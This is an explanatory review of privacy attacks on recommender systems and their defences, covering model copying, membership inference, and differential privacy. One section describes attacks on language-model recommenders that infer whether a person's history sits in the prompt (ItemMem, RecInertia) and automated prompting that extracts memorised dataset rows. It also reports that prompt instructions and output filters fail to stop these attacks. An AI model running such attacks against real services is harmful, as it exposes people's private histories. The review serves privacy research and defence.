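An attacker can use a surrogate model to obtain information the target hides, such as the scores, ranks and similarities listed in Gu and Chen's (2025) survey of membership attacks. The attacker still needs the person's history, and the basic version of the attack also needs data like the target's. A data-free variant uses synthetic data instead, but Gu and Chen report that it is less effective. They also consider it unclear whether the approach works beyond sequential recommenders.

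However, the surrogate's scores are not the same as the target's. With margins of 0.5 and random items at zero, scores of 3, 2 and 1 for a three-item list give zero loss under Yue's formula, and so do scores of 30, 20 and 10. Training therefore doesn't push the surrogate toward the target's own gaps between items. The likelihood-ratio attack by He, Gu and Chen needs the target's exact probability, so it would have to use an estimate.

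### Does a copy inherit traces of individuals?

A copy can't contain more information about the training data than the target's answers and the attacker's own data contained, so training on those answers can't add information about a person whose records didn't affect them. Even when a person's records did affect the answers, the copy may or may not pick up the effect, and its agreement score doesn't show whether it has.

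In the film example, the item-based recommender gives Ana the same top-2 list whether or not it trained on her row. A copy that reproduces this list has an agreement of 1 with both versions, so the attacker can't use it to tell which version they copied.

Agreement between the copy and the original is also far from perfect in the published tests. At an agreement of 0.75, the copy gets two or three of the top ten items wrong on average. Experiments by Oh and colleagues showed that one person's influence need not be tiny, but the attacker would have to distinguish it from the copy's own mistakes.

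The tests also don't compare members with non-members. Yue and colleagues held back only the last two items of each user's history, so every person in their test was also in the training data. A copy that agreed with the target better on members could get the same average as one that agreed equally well on everyone. In tests by Zhao, Sun and colleagues, copies trained on real people's histories scored 0.714 and copies trained on invented ones scored 0.697, so the measure barely distinguishes the two.

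An attacker might try to improve the attack by sending Ana's own history to the target and training the surrogate on the answer. That would make Ana a member of the surrogate's training data. The surrogate might then fit her history unusually well because of the attacker's own query, even if the target had never trained on her history.

Some evidence on the other side comes from models that are not recommenders. *LoMime* (2026) describes copying classifiers that return only a label, then running membership tests on the copies without further queries to the originals. It finds that the copies can reproduce membership signals. A recommender's copy might do so too, because an ordered list of 100 items carries more information than one label.

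A direct test would start with targets trained with and without a group of users, as in a fair test of membership inference, and copy them all using the same invented histories. If an attack on the copies could distinguish the targets trained on the group from the others, traces of those users would have survived copying. Yue and colleagues instead tested whether a copy helps an attacker push chosen products up the target's recommendation lists. It does, but this manipulates recommendations without revealing anyone's records.

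### What a copy can reveal without such traces

A copy also contains a vector for every item. Several privacy attacks need these vectors and usually get them from a table of ratings. Sato (2022), in *Towards Principled User-side Recommender Systems*, shows that an outsider can in principle recover such vectors from lists of related items alone. In the theory, each item has a hidden position, and the service lists the K nearest items as related.

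The lists form a network, with an arrow from each item to its listed neighbours. These neighbours are close in a crowded part of the map and far away in an empty part, so the arrows differ in length. The outsider can estimate the lengths because the pattern of arrows shows where the map is crowded. Adding the lengths along the shortest route between two items approximates the distance between them, and these distances determine a map.

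This works only if the lists show nearest neighbours, unaltered by promotions or other rules. The guarantee is for very large catalogues, with lists that get longer as the catalogue grows. With few items, many different maps can produce the same lists. For example, three items at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line produce the same ranked lists as three at 0, 1 and 5. Even with many items, nobody can recover the map's location, orientation or scale, because shifting, turning, mirroring or uniformly enlarging the map leaves every list the same.

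That is enough for some attacks. The shadow-free attack by Chi and colleagues depends only on which of two distances is greater, and none of those changes affects that. An attacker might therefore replace the ratings table with vectors from public lists or from a copy, although Chi and colleagues did not try this. The vectors describe items, so on their own they don't show what anyone watched.

A copy may be more dangerous when used to infer a person's history from a list the attacker has seen. The attack by Xin and colleagues needs thousands of matched lists and histories from other users, and a copy could generate these pairs without further requests to the provider. The attacker could also run many candidate histories through the copy and keep those that produce a list like Ana's. This needs no trace of Ana in the model, so it would threaten Finn just as much. Errors in the copy would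 affect the results, and even with a perfect copy some of the remaining candidates would be wrong, because people as different as Ana and Dev can get similar lists.

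## What changes when the recommender is a language model?

Attackers can use a language model to play an imaginary customer, and some services now use one to make recommendations. In *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which the language model generates the recommendations from those in which it helps an ordinary recommender, for instance by turning product descriptions into vectors. Their examples of commercial systems that use language models include Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, Kuaishou's OneRec and ByteDance's HLLM.

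### Where the personal data sits

A language model that recommends films can draw on personal data from three places. The first is the text its developer originally trained it on, much of it from the internet. That text may include public reviews and published rating datasets but shouldn't include a film service's private records. The second is the service's own customer histories, written out as sentences, which the service may use to train the model further (fine-tuning). The third is the prompt, the text the model receives with each request, where the service can also put histories.

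A prompt usually describes what the person asking has watched. It may also contain worked examples from other customers, which show the model what a good recommendation looks like (in-context learning). When Finn asks the film service for suggestions, the model might receive this:

> You recommend films. Here are two examples from our service.
>
> A user watched Crypt and Fang. Recommended: Howl, Roses.
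>
> A user watched Paris and Roses. Recommended: Vows, Howl.
>
> The next user watched Paris. Recommend two films, best first.

Finn sees only the two titles the model returns, but the first example is Ana's complete history and the second is Eva's, and both can affect which titles it returns.

The survey by He and colleagues therefore separates membership in the training data from membership in the prompt. Ana's records can be in the prompt even if no model has trained on them. Her membership in the prompt can also change from one request to the next, because the service may choose new examples each time.

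### Is someone's history in the prompt?

*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that test whether a particular person's history is among the examples in the model's prompt. The attacker already knows that history and some of the recommendations the person has received. The attacks need only the text of the model's answers, not probabilities.

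The first attack, ItemMem, relies on the model's tendency to repeat recommendations from its examples. The attacker sends an ordinary request with Ana's history, then counts how many of the returned films were also in Ana's earlier recommendations. If the count exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that Ana's example is in the prompt. Roses would be stronger evidence than Howl, because a model without Ana's example might still suggest Howl to a horror fan but would be unlikely to add a romance.

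RecInertia changes the history and checks whether the answer changes with it:

1. The attacker replaces one or more items in the person's history with very different ones, such as Fang with Vows.
2. The attacker requests recommendations for the altered history.
3. The attacker joins the recommended titles into one text, turns it into a vector with a public language model, and does the same for the original recommendations.
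4. If the cosine similarity of the two vectors is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the person is in the prompt.

The idea is that when someone's history is altered, the model keeps to the original answer if that person is an example in the prompt, and otherwise changes its answer to fit the altered history. Replacing more items doesn't always help, and He et al. suggest this is because after too many changes the model relies on the new history instead of the example.

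An earlier version of the paper calls these attacks memorization and poisoning, and tests two others. The inquiry attack asks the model whether it has seen a user with this history. The similarity attack, adapted from attacks on older recommenders, measures how similar the person's history is to the recommendations.

The tests used six open models: Mistral 7B (2023), Llama 3 8B (2024), and Gemma 3 4B, Llama 4 109B and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B (all 2025). The histories came from MovieLens-1M and from Amazon's book and beauty data. In the detailed results for Mistral, Llama 4 and the larger GPT-OSS, the memorization and poisoning attacks worked best. Inquiry was much weaker than memorization, and similarity was the weakest of the four. The two newer models seemed more vulnerable than Mistral. The tests included no proprietary models, and all six models are at least a year old, so the results may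 not hold for the models services use now.

He and colleagues measure success as the attack advantage, 2 × (accuracy − 0.5), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. In the earlier version, each test used 100 people who were in a prompt and 100 who were not. With so few people, pure guessing would typically produce a measured advantage about 0.07 above or below 0. The researchers also chose the thresholds that worked best, which a real attacker could not do.

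These tests are fairer in one respect than most tests on training data, because the same model handles members and non-members with the same prompt. The attack therefore can't succeed merely because one group gets personal lists and the other gets popular items. But the earlier recommendations came from LightGCN, a conventional recommender. On a real service, the language model might have made them itself. It could then recommend many of the same films to a non-member again, and ItemMem would produce more false positives.

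### Why the number of examples matters

The prompts contained one, five or ten examples. He and colleagues list both this number and the position of the person's example among the factors that influence the attacks. The number of examples also limits how many people a prompt can expose. Suppose a service with 10,000 users picks ten of them at random for its prompt. An attack that flags 90% of the people in the prompt and 5% of everyone else would flag nine people correctly and about 500 wrongly, so fewer than 2% of the people it flags would be in the prompt. With one example in the prompt, that figure would be about 0.2%.

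Some services instead choose examples that resemble the request. An attacker who sends Ana's history might then get the service to retrieve Ana's own record, since it would be the closest match. This would make a positive answer more likely to be right, but the answer would show only that the service holds the record and can use it as an example. The tests drew their examples at random, so they don't measure this effect.

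Getting the model to repeat its examples word for word would be more serious than ItemMem or RecInertia, because the attacker could read histories they didn't already know. He et al. consider such requests easy to block, so they designed attacks that look like normal requests.

### When the histories are in a fine-tuning set

Fine-tuning leaves no user history in the prompt for the model to repeat, so the attacker has to look for traces in the model's parameters. *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. Each record in the paper's tests combines a user's history with a yes-or-no question and its answer. For films and books, the question is whether the user will like a given item. For music and web bookmarks, it is whether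 the user will give a new artist or bookmark a particular tag. The attacker already knows 5% of the records in the fine-tuning set and has other records that were not in it.

The attacker trains the small model on the known non-members, then on the known members, with these losses:

non-members: (1 − α) × hard + α × soft

members: α × hard + (1 − α) × soft

The hard loss measures the small model's error in labelling records as members or non-members. The soft loss measures how far its outputs are from the target's. With α at 0.9, the small model mostly imitates the target on non-members and mostly learns to give the right label on members. The attacker then trains a simple classifier on the small model's confidence, entropy (how spread out its probabilities are), loss and the output of a hidden layer.

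The losses and hidden layers come from the attacker's own model, but the attack still requires more than black-box access because it uses the target's logits, the raw scores from which a language model calculates the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. A service that returns only film titles doesn't reveal them. Li and colleagues call their setting "gray-box" and leave a black-box version to future work.

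The table gives the AUC when the small model came from the same family as the target.

| Target | Last.fm (music) | MovieLens (films) | Book-Crossing (books) | Delicious (web bookmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (2019) | 0.345 | 0.687 | 0.509 | 0.493 |
| T5-base (2020) | 0.602 | 0.904 | 0.896 | 0.682 |
| Llama 3 3B (2024) | 0.657 | 0.991 | 0.775 | 0.601 |

The attack nearly always succeeded against the Llama model on films, but did no better than guessing against GPT-2 on three of the datasets. It also depended on using a small model from the same family as the target. With a small model from another family, the AUC against Llama fell to 0.730 or lower on films and 0.490 or lower on books.

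Even the high scores may not show that the target retains traces of its members' data. Most of the published percentages fit a test on 22 members and 22 non-members for Last.fm, and 80 of each for MovieLens. Those 80 members would be a fifth of the 400 MovieLens members the attacker knew. If the small model had already trained on them, the attack could have succeeded by recognising the small model's own training data. Adding to this doubt, the best setting for Book-Crossing and Delicious was α = 1, at which the small model learns nothing from the target's outputs on members.

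Li and colleagues also conclude that existing membership tests for language models don't work reliably on recommenders. One of these tests, min-k%++, looks at the least probable words in a record, on the theory that a model gives them higher probabilities if it has trained on that record. Against the Llama model on films, its AUC was only 0.091, but reversing its ranking would give 0.909. An attacker who already knew 5% of the members could discover that the ranking needed reversing. The test requires the target's word probabilities but no second model.

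### Has the model already read the dataset?

A language model may have been trained on a public dataset long before a service fine-tunes the model. In *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026) tested how much of MovieLens-1M they could extract from 2024 Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The dataset has separate files for films, users and ratings. Each row in the users file gives an ID number, gender, age, occupation and postcode, and each row in the ratings file contains only numbers.

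In their most successful method, the researchers had a language model write 100 candidate prompts, scored each by how many rows it recovered exactly, and had the model use the best ones to write better prompts. The method recovered up to 18.1% of the film rows from the smaller model and 26% from the larger one, but less than 0.1% of the user and rating rows.

Colacicco and colleagues conclude that user and rating data are hard to extract with any of the methods they tried. But they also quote a 2025 study of the same two models by Di Palma and colleagues, whose handwritten prompts recovered only 2% to 3% of the film rows, but 11% to 13% of the user rows and about 6% of the ratings. The failure of automatic prompts to extract personal rows is therefore poor evidence that a model can't reproduce them. Di Palma and colleagues also recovered 80.76% of the film rows from GPT-4o (2024) and 7.65%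 from Llama 3.3 70B (2024).

Film titles are public, so a model could have learned them from many other sources. In another test, Colacicco and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter model's internal activations to tell real titles from invented ones, with 92% to 94% accuracy. They acknowledge that this may show only that the model has learned which films exist. The same test was barely better than guessing on users and ratings. These results don't directly apply to a private film service, whose records were never published.

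Memorisation by the language model affects experiments that use MovieLens. A standard test hides the last film each person rated and asks the recommender to predict it. If the model was trained on the ratings file, its training data may have included the answer, so a high score could reflect memorisation instead of skill at recommending. Di Palma and colleagues found that models which had memorised more of the dataset also tended to recommend better on it. This doesn't prove that memorisation caused the better scores, since a more capable model might both memorise more and recommend better.

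In privacy tests, researchers may label some MovieLens users as non-members because they excluded those users from fine-tuning, even though the model's original training data covered all the users. This could hide a real difference between members and non-members.

He et al. checked whether memorisation could have affected their attacks on prompts. They gave the models all but the last of a MovieLens user's films and asked for the missing one. Llama 8B was right 0.03% of the time, Mistral 0.18% and GPT-OSS 120B 0.22%. A random pick from the dataset's roughly 3,700 films would be right about 0.03% of the time. There is therefore little sign that these models could recall a person's history in this form, though a model might still reproduce rows of ID numbers without connecting them to film titles.

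### What do a language model's item vectors give away?

A language model that only helps an ordinary recommender creates a different risk. A service may use one to turn each item's description into a vector, called an embedding, and share the embeddings with another company, believing that nobody can read them. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) tested that belief with six small encoders from around 2021.

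The attacker has the vectors and knows which encoder made them. They run public titles or descriptions through the same encoder, then rank these candidates by cosine similarity to each exposed vector. The success measure is mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct item's rank. If the correct titles for three vectors rank first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58. Random ordering of 5,000 candidates would score about 0.002.

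The table gives the range across the six encoders with 5,000 items.

| Text behind the exposed vectors | Text the attacker has | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description | Title | 0.91–0.99 | 0.64–0.90 |
| Description | Title | 0.69–0.88 | 0.34–0.59 |
| Description | A different description, written by GPT-OSS 20B (2025) | 0.61–0.73 | 0.33–0.61 |

An attacker can therefore identify many items without the service's own text. Beková and Alves also rewrote the film descriptions to remove names and other direct identifiers. An attacker with only titles then scored 0.06 to 0.09, but one with descriptions still scored 0.32 to 0.37. The recommender's predictions also became less accurate.

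An attacker who knows which film each vector represents can learn about a person only if they also have a table of users' ratings in which vectors replace the titles. Suppose they know a few films Ana has rated and the ratings she gave. For each user in the table, they take each of these films, find the most similar film that the user gave the same rating, and add up the similarities. The user with the highest total is the best match. In tests on MovieLens, a small number of known ratings was often enough to find the right person, which would expose the rest of that person's ratings.

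An outsider who sees only recommendations would not have the vectors or the ratings table. A company that receives both from the service could carry out this attack, as could someone who steals them.

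## What can a provider do, and what does it cost?

A provider can change what the recommender returns, how it trains, or which records it trains on. Changes to the output are usually the easiest because they don't require a new model, but each tends to stop one attack without preventing the others.

### Randomising the popular items

Zhang and colleagues proposed popularity randomisation, which gives each non-member a random tenth of a pool of popular items. For lists of 100, the pool contains 1,000 items, more than a quarter of the films in MovieLens-1M.

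The defence lowered the attack's AUC by more than 12% for the item-based recommender, 33% for the latent factor model and 41% for neural collaborative filtering. On the music data, the attack still had an AUC of 0.576 against the neural recommender but did no better than guessing against the latent factor model, so the largest percentage drop doesn't mean the best protection. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak protection of the item-based recommender to its simplicity, which makes it easy to imitate.

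In one test with the item-based recommender on MovieLens, recommendations became only 2% less accurate. Members' lists don't change, so the loss of accuracy affects only newcomers.

The survey by He and colleagues doubts that the defence is practical, because many services now give newcomers personal lists. The defence also doesn't protect someone like Finn, whose list changes after his first click. An attacker could also get around it by opening several empty accounts. The shadow-free attack needs only the average of the popular items, which the attacker could work out from those accounts even if each got a different random list.

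### Replacing some of the items

A service can also put unrelated items into personal lists. Xin and colleagues found that replacing a random fifth of the recommended items on Zhihu weakened their reconstruction of past clicks by about 40%, but also lowered recommendation accuracy (the share of shown items that the person clicked) by about 20%. Accuracy falls by roughly the share of items replaced because a random item from a large catalogue is almost never one the person wants.

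Replacing the items most similar to the person's past clicks hid more of the history but reduced accuracy more than replacing the least similar ones. Substitutes drawn evenly from the whole catalogue weakened the attack most, but popular substitutes did less harm to the recommendations.

These results probably overstate the protection, because Xin and colleagues trained the attack on unaltered lists and tested it on altered ones. An attacker who trained on altered lists could learn to discount items that don't fit. An attacker could also pick out the substitutes by requesting the list repeatedly. If the service picks new substitutes each time and the list otherwise stays the same, a genuine item appears in about eight lists out of ten, and a random one hardly ever appears twice. The service could prevent this by keeping the same substitutes for each person.

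Zhao and colleagues tried a similar defence against model copying, replacing a random tenth of each list. For a NARM recommender on Amazon Beauty, the table shows how many of the target's top ten items also appeared in the copy's top ten.

| Histories the attacker sends | Agreement without the defence | Agreement with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.626 | 0.356 |
| Random picks from the target's lists | 0.321 | 0.323 |
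| A language model's picks plus random items | 0.639 | 0.448 |

The defence spoiled the two better copies but did not affect the worst one. Zhao and colleagues call its effect on recommendations slight but did not measure it. On average, a customer who looks at ten items would see one random item.

### Showing less, and showing it later

Shorter recommendation lists weaken the shadow attack and model copying, but not the shadow-free attack. They weaken the shadow attack only below about 50 items, so cutting a list from 100 to 50 does little against it. Few customers read past the first 20 items, so a shop loses little by capping the list.

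Hiding scores costs customers nothing, since they rarely see them, and it blocks the direct form of the likelihood-ratio attack.

Rate limits mainly help against attacks that copy the recommender. If each account can request 1,000 lists a day, an attack that needs 250,000 lists would take 250 days with one account but only one day with 250 accounts, so the service must also make it hard to open accounts in bulk. The limit wouldn't affect a membership attack that needs one or two lists.

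Updating public lists of related items less often protects against attackers who watch for changes. If a shop with 20 orders a day updates its lists weekly, each update combines about 140 orders, which makes it harder to trace a change to one customer. However, new products take longer to appear. A shop could also withhold lists for products with few buyers, where one purchase has the greatest effect, but people looking for obscure products probably benefit most from those lists.

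### Instructions and filters for language models

When a language model makes the recommendations, a provider can instruct it not to reveal the example histories in its prompt. According to the survey by He and colleagues, careful instructions reduced some attacks but did not reliably stop those that look for repeated recommendations or for answers that barely change when the history is altered.

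An output filter uses a second model to check each answer and ask for a new one if it seems to reveal an example. This also had limited success. If Ana's history is in the prompt and the model recommends Howl and Roses, the answer contains nothing that looks private. The attacker gets the evidence by comparing the answer with earlier recommendations, which the filter doesn't see.

Prompt ensembling, which researchers developed for other tasks, runs the same request with several prompts and combines the answers. With ten prompts that each contain a different customer's history, Ana's history can affect only one answer in ten, but the service has to run the model ten times. Filling a single prompt with invented customers takes less computation and removes the risk to customers whose histories would otherwise be used as examples. However, it may make the recommendations worse, and it doesn't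 protect records used in fine-tuning.

### What differential privacy guarantees

The defences so far respond to known attacks. Differential privacy limits every attack on the training data, including ones nobody has thought of. It requires randomness in training, usually in the form of added noise. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

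Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε (epsilon) means that one record can change the probability of any result only a little. The term δ (delta) allows for a small extra difference and is often set to 1 divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the results that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate, so

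TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Suppose δ is negligible and the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 1%. The attack can then find at most 2.7% of members at ε = 1 and at most 20% at ε = 3. At ε = 5, the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit because it exceeds 100%. Exchanging D and D′ in the definition gives a limit of 99.3%, which is still too high to be reassuring.

The guarantee applies to the trained model, so more requests don't weaken it, and a copy made from the model's answers can't reveal more. It doesn't cover how the service uses a person's history after training. A housemate who saw Ana's list could still learn that she likes horror, because the service reads her history to produce it. The guarantee also doesn't hide general patterns that let someone guess Finn's tastes from other people's data.

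### One purchase or one person?

The meaning of ε depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one interaction, the guarantee hides whether Ana watched Fang, but not necessarily whether Ana is in the data. Removing her k interactions one at a time can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε at each step, and so by up to e^(kε) in total.

Ten interactions at ε = 0.1 therefore give ε = 1 for the whole person, which is still useful. But MovieLens-1M has about 166 ratings per user, which gives ε = 16.6, or a factor of about 16 million. This is the worst case, and an actual attack may achieve far less, but the guarantee is no longer useful. To protect whole people, the provider must treat each person's entire history as one record, which normally requires more noise.

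### How much accuracy does privacy cost?

Chi and colleagues tested noise as a defense against their attack on hybrid recommenders. They added it to members' histories, aiming for differential privacy for each user's whole history. Differential privacy limits how often any attack can correctly tell members from non-members. With equal numbers of each and a negligible δ, the maximum is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The table compares this limit with the results for DropoutNet on MovieLens-100K, where the attack was right 91.0% of the time without noise.

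| Stated ε | Highest accuracy the guarantee allows | Accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 78.4% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 51.0% |

The first two results exceed the limit, assuming the groups were equal in size. Explaining them by a larger δ would require values of about 0.25 for the first and 0.43 for the second, far too high for a meaningful guarantee. Either the noise was too weak for the stated ε, or the attack detected something the guarantee doesn't cover, such as whether the service used a person's history to make the list.

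At ε = 0.1 the attack did no better than guessing. Enough noise to erase all personalisation would also have stopped the attack, and Chi and colleagues do not report how good the recommendations were at that setting.

Other studies did measure the loss in recommendation quality, and it was large. The survey by He and colleagues cites a test on a centralised recommender in which noise made the attack 40% less effective and the recommendations 90% worse. On a federated recommender, noise added on people's devices made the attack up to 67% less effective and reduced recommendation accuracy by 65%. Both trade-offs were poor, but the survey doesn't give the ε for either, so the results don't show how much accuracy a provider must lose to offer a given privacy guarantee.

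Regularisation is a milder defence that adds a penalty to the training objective to discourage differences an attacker could use. Zhong and colleagues tested a version against MINER, the attack on single interactions. In this version, the provider trains a stand-in attacker and penalises the difference between its predictions for members and non-members. This improved protection by up to 37.8% and reduced recommendation quality by up to 12.7%.

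A version for social recommenders compares the stand-in attacker's scores for friends and for strangers:

penalty = √((difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²)

If friends' scores average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and strangers' scores average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the penalty is √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.32. This method improved protection by at most 6.0% and reduced quality by up to 9.7%. Neither method guarantees protection, since a real attacker may use patterns that the stand-in missed.

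### Hiding gender and age

Some defences try to remove a personal attribute from the model instead of hiding who was in the data. RAID, by Feng and colleagues, first trains an ordinary recommender. It then calculates a central distribution for the users' vectors and continues training with a penalty that pulls the vectors of each group, such as men or women, towards that distribution. If the groups' vectors end up with the same distribution, no classifier can use them to tell the groups apart.

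Feng and colleagues compared RAID with three other defences on four datasets and three recommenders. Balanced accuracy is the attacker's average success across the groups, and NDCG measures ranking quality, giving more credit for correct items near the top.

| Defence | Average fall in the attacker's balanced accuracy | Average fall in NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the finished model's vectors | 19.2% | 59.4% |
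| Attribute unlearning after training | 21.6% | 8.5% |
| Adversarial training (against a stand-in attacker) | 13.0% | 14.8% |
| RAID | 28.9% | 6.0% |

The 59.4% figure doesn't represent differential privacy in general, because a model can't adjust to noise added after training. The averages also hide some serious failures. On Last.fm data with neural collaborative filtering, adversarial training made gender much easier to detect, raising the attacker's balanced accuracy from 71.6% to 98.2%. RAID lowered it to 50%, which is equivalent to guessing, but with the graph-based recommender LightGCN on the same data, RAID lowered the attacker's accuracy only from 73.1% to 64.4%.

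The attacker in these tests could read the users' vectors, which an outsider cannot. RAID is more useful against an employee or a thief with access to the model than against someone who sees only recommendations, since top-K lists revealed gender only weakly in the tests by Slokom and colleagues.

### A limit for social recommendations

*Personalized Social Recommendations* (Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma, 2011) proves that part of the accuracy lost by protecting privacy is unavoidable when a recommender relies entirely on links between people or between people and items. Better methods therefore can't eliminate all of the loss seen in experiments on such systems. In the extreme case that the paper starts from, someone has one friend and the service recommends whatever that person's friends buy, so the recommendations reveal the friend's purchases.

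Their model recommends one candidate to one person and protects each link with ε-differential privacy (δ is zero). Every candidate has a utility, for example the number of friends they share with the person. An algorithm's accuracy is its expected utility divided by the highest available utility, in the worst case. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Utility depends only on a candidate's place in the network, not on who the candidate is.
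- A small group of candidates has a large share of the total utility.
- The algorithm recommends a better candidate with a higher probability than a worse one.

Suppose 100 candidates in a network of a million people share at least one friend with Ana, and nobody shares more than four. Everyone else has a utility of zero, so an algorithm with an accuracy of one half must choose from the 100 at least half the time. The other million or so people share the remaining probability of at most one half, so at least one of them, say Zoe, has at most about a one in two million chance of being chosen.

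If Zoe now gains links to five of Ana's friends, she becomes the best candidate, and the algorithm must recommend her with a probability of at least about one in 200, which is 10,000 times as high as before. Differential privacy allows each link to change the probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so e^(5ε) must be at least 10,000, and ε must be at least 1.8. For a smaller ε, the algorithm has to be less accurate.

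The required ε falls as more links are needed to turn a stranger into the best candidate, and the number of links needed depends on how many friends Ana has. The paper shows that recommendations based on shared friends can be both accurate and private only for people whose number of connections grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the size of the network. This excludes people with few connections, who are also the people a service knows least about.

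Machanavajjhala and colleagues also tested two private algorithms on real networks. One adds random noise to each candidate's utility and recommends the candidate with the highest result. The other picks at random, with better candidates more likely to be picked. For most people, even the theoretical limit meant a harsh trade-off between privacy and accuracy, and for many of them the two algorithms came close to that limit.

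The result rules out an algorithm that is accurate for everyone and strongly protects every link. It doesn't rule out algorithms that are accurate on average, use a larger ε, or also draw on information such as genres. Nor does it limit film recommenders in general. Machanavajjhala and colleagues cite earlier work that adapted leading algorithms from the Netflix contest to make private film recommendations.

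### Taking records out

Unlearning removes a person's influence from a trained model, for instance after they ask the service to delete their data. Exact unlearning produces a model that never used their records, most simply by deleting the records and retraining from scratch. A service that already retrains every week needs no special technique, but the person's data still influences the model until the next retraining.

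For models that take a lot of computation to retrain, the survey by He and colleagues describes methods that split the data into parts, train a small model on each and combine their answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only one small model. With ten parts, that model covers a tenth of the data, but ten requests from users assigned to parts at random affect six or seven parts on average. Splitting also makes the recommendations worse, because the small models can't learn patterns that span several parts. A method called RecEraser reduces this loss by keeping similar users or items in the same part.

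Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead. Some methods estimate how much the deleted records changed the parameters and subtract that effect. Others continue training on the remaining data. Both approaches are faster, but they don't guarantee that the person's influence is gone, and an outsider would have trouble checking.

Deleting someone's data can also expose them. An attacker who compared Ana's recommendations before and after Chloe left the film service could infer part of Chloe's history.

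### Scoring the risk of each record

A provider that can't afford to protect everything equally could start with the most exposed records. RecPS, by He and colleagues, gives each interaction the score

ln(TPR / FPR)

The score comes from the differential privacy limit with δ left out. Suppose an attack flags Ana's viewing of Crypt in 40% of the models trained on it and 2% of those trained without it. The score is then ln(40/2), or about 3.0. If both rates were 5%, the score would be zero.

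The provider estimates the scores by running the likelihood-ratio attack on its own model, using shadow models trained on random halves of its data. An outsider can't do this without the training data and the target's probabilities, so Ana would have to rely on the service for the score. A low score is evidence only about the attack the provider used, and a stronger attack might find more.

He and colleagues derive an upper limit for a whole person by adding up the scores of all that person's interactions. They report the average instead, so that people with long histories don't automatically look risky, but an average can hide a single high-scoring record. Someone with one interaction at 3.0 and 99 at zero averages 0.03, well below someone whose only interaction scores 0.5.

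In simulated deletion requests, removing all of a user's data could noticeably damage the recommender. He et al. propose removing only the interactions with the highest risk scores, which keeps more of the data. These scores measure how easy an interaction is to detect, not how much its exposure would hurt. A person may care more about a low-scoring purchase of medicine than a high-scoring purchase of an obscure album, so the provider would still need to ask users which interactions are sensitive.

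### When does a model count as anonymous in Europe?

EU data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a provider has a strong reason to argue that its trained model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out the test for whether a model is anonymous in December 2024 (Opinion 28/2024).

According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by statistical inference. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely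 to use.

Authorities decide case by case and expect documentation. They can look at how the provider chose and reduced the training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how it limits outputs. They can also ask for tests against known attacks, including membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction of training data. If the documents don't support the provider's claim, an authority can find that the provider has failed to show it complies with the law.

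A matrix factorisation model that stores a vector under each customer's ID would have difficulty passing the test, regardless of what its recommendation lists reveal. A model that keeps only item vectors is more likely to pass. Domingo-Ferrer's argument that most attacks are weak in practice could also help a provider, because the test concerns means that people are reasonably likely to use.

Most published tests can't tell whether recommendations reflect a person's data in the training set or the history the service uses to personalise them. A provider could give an authority better evidence by training one model with a set of customer histories and another without them, then comparing what the two recommend for those histories. Even if the model passed this test, the customer histories the service stores to make recommendations would still be personal data.
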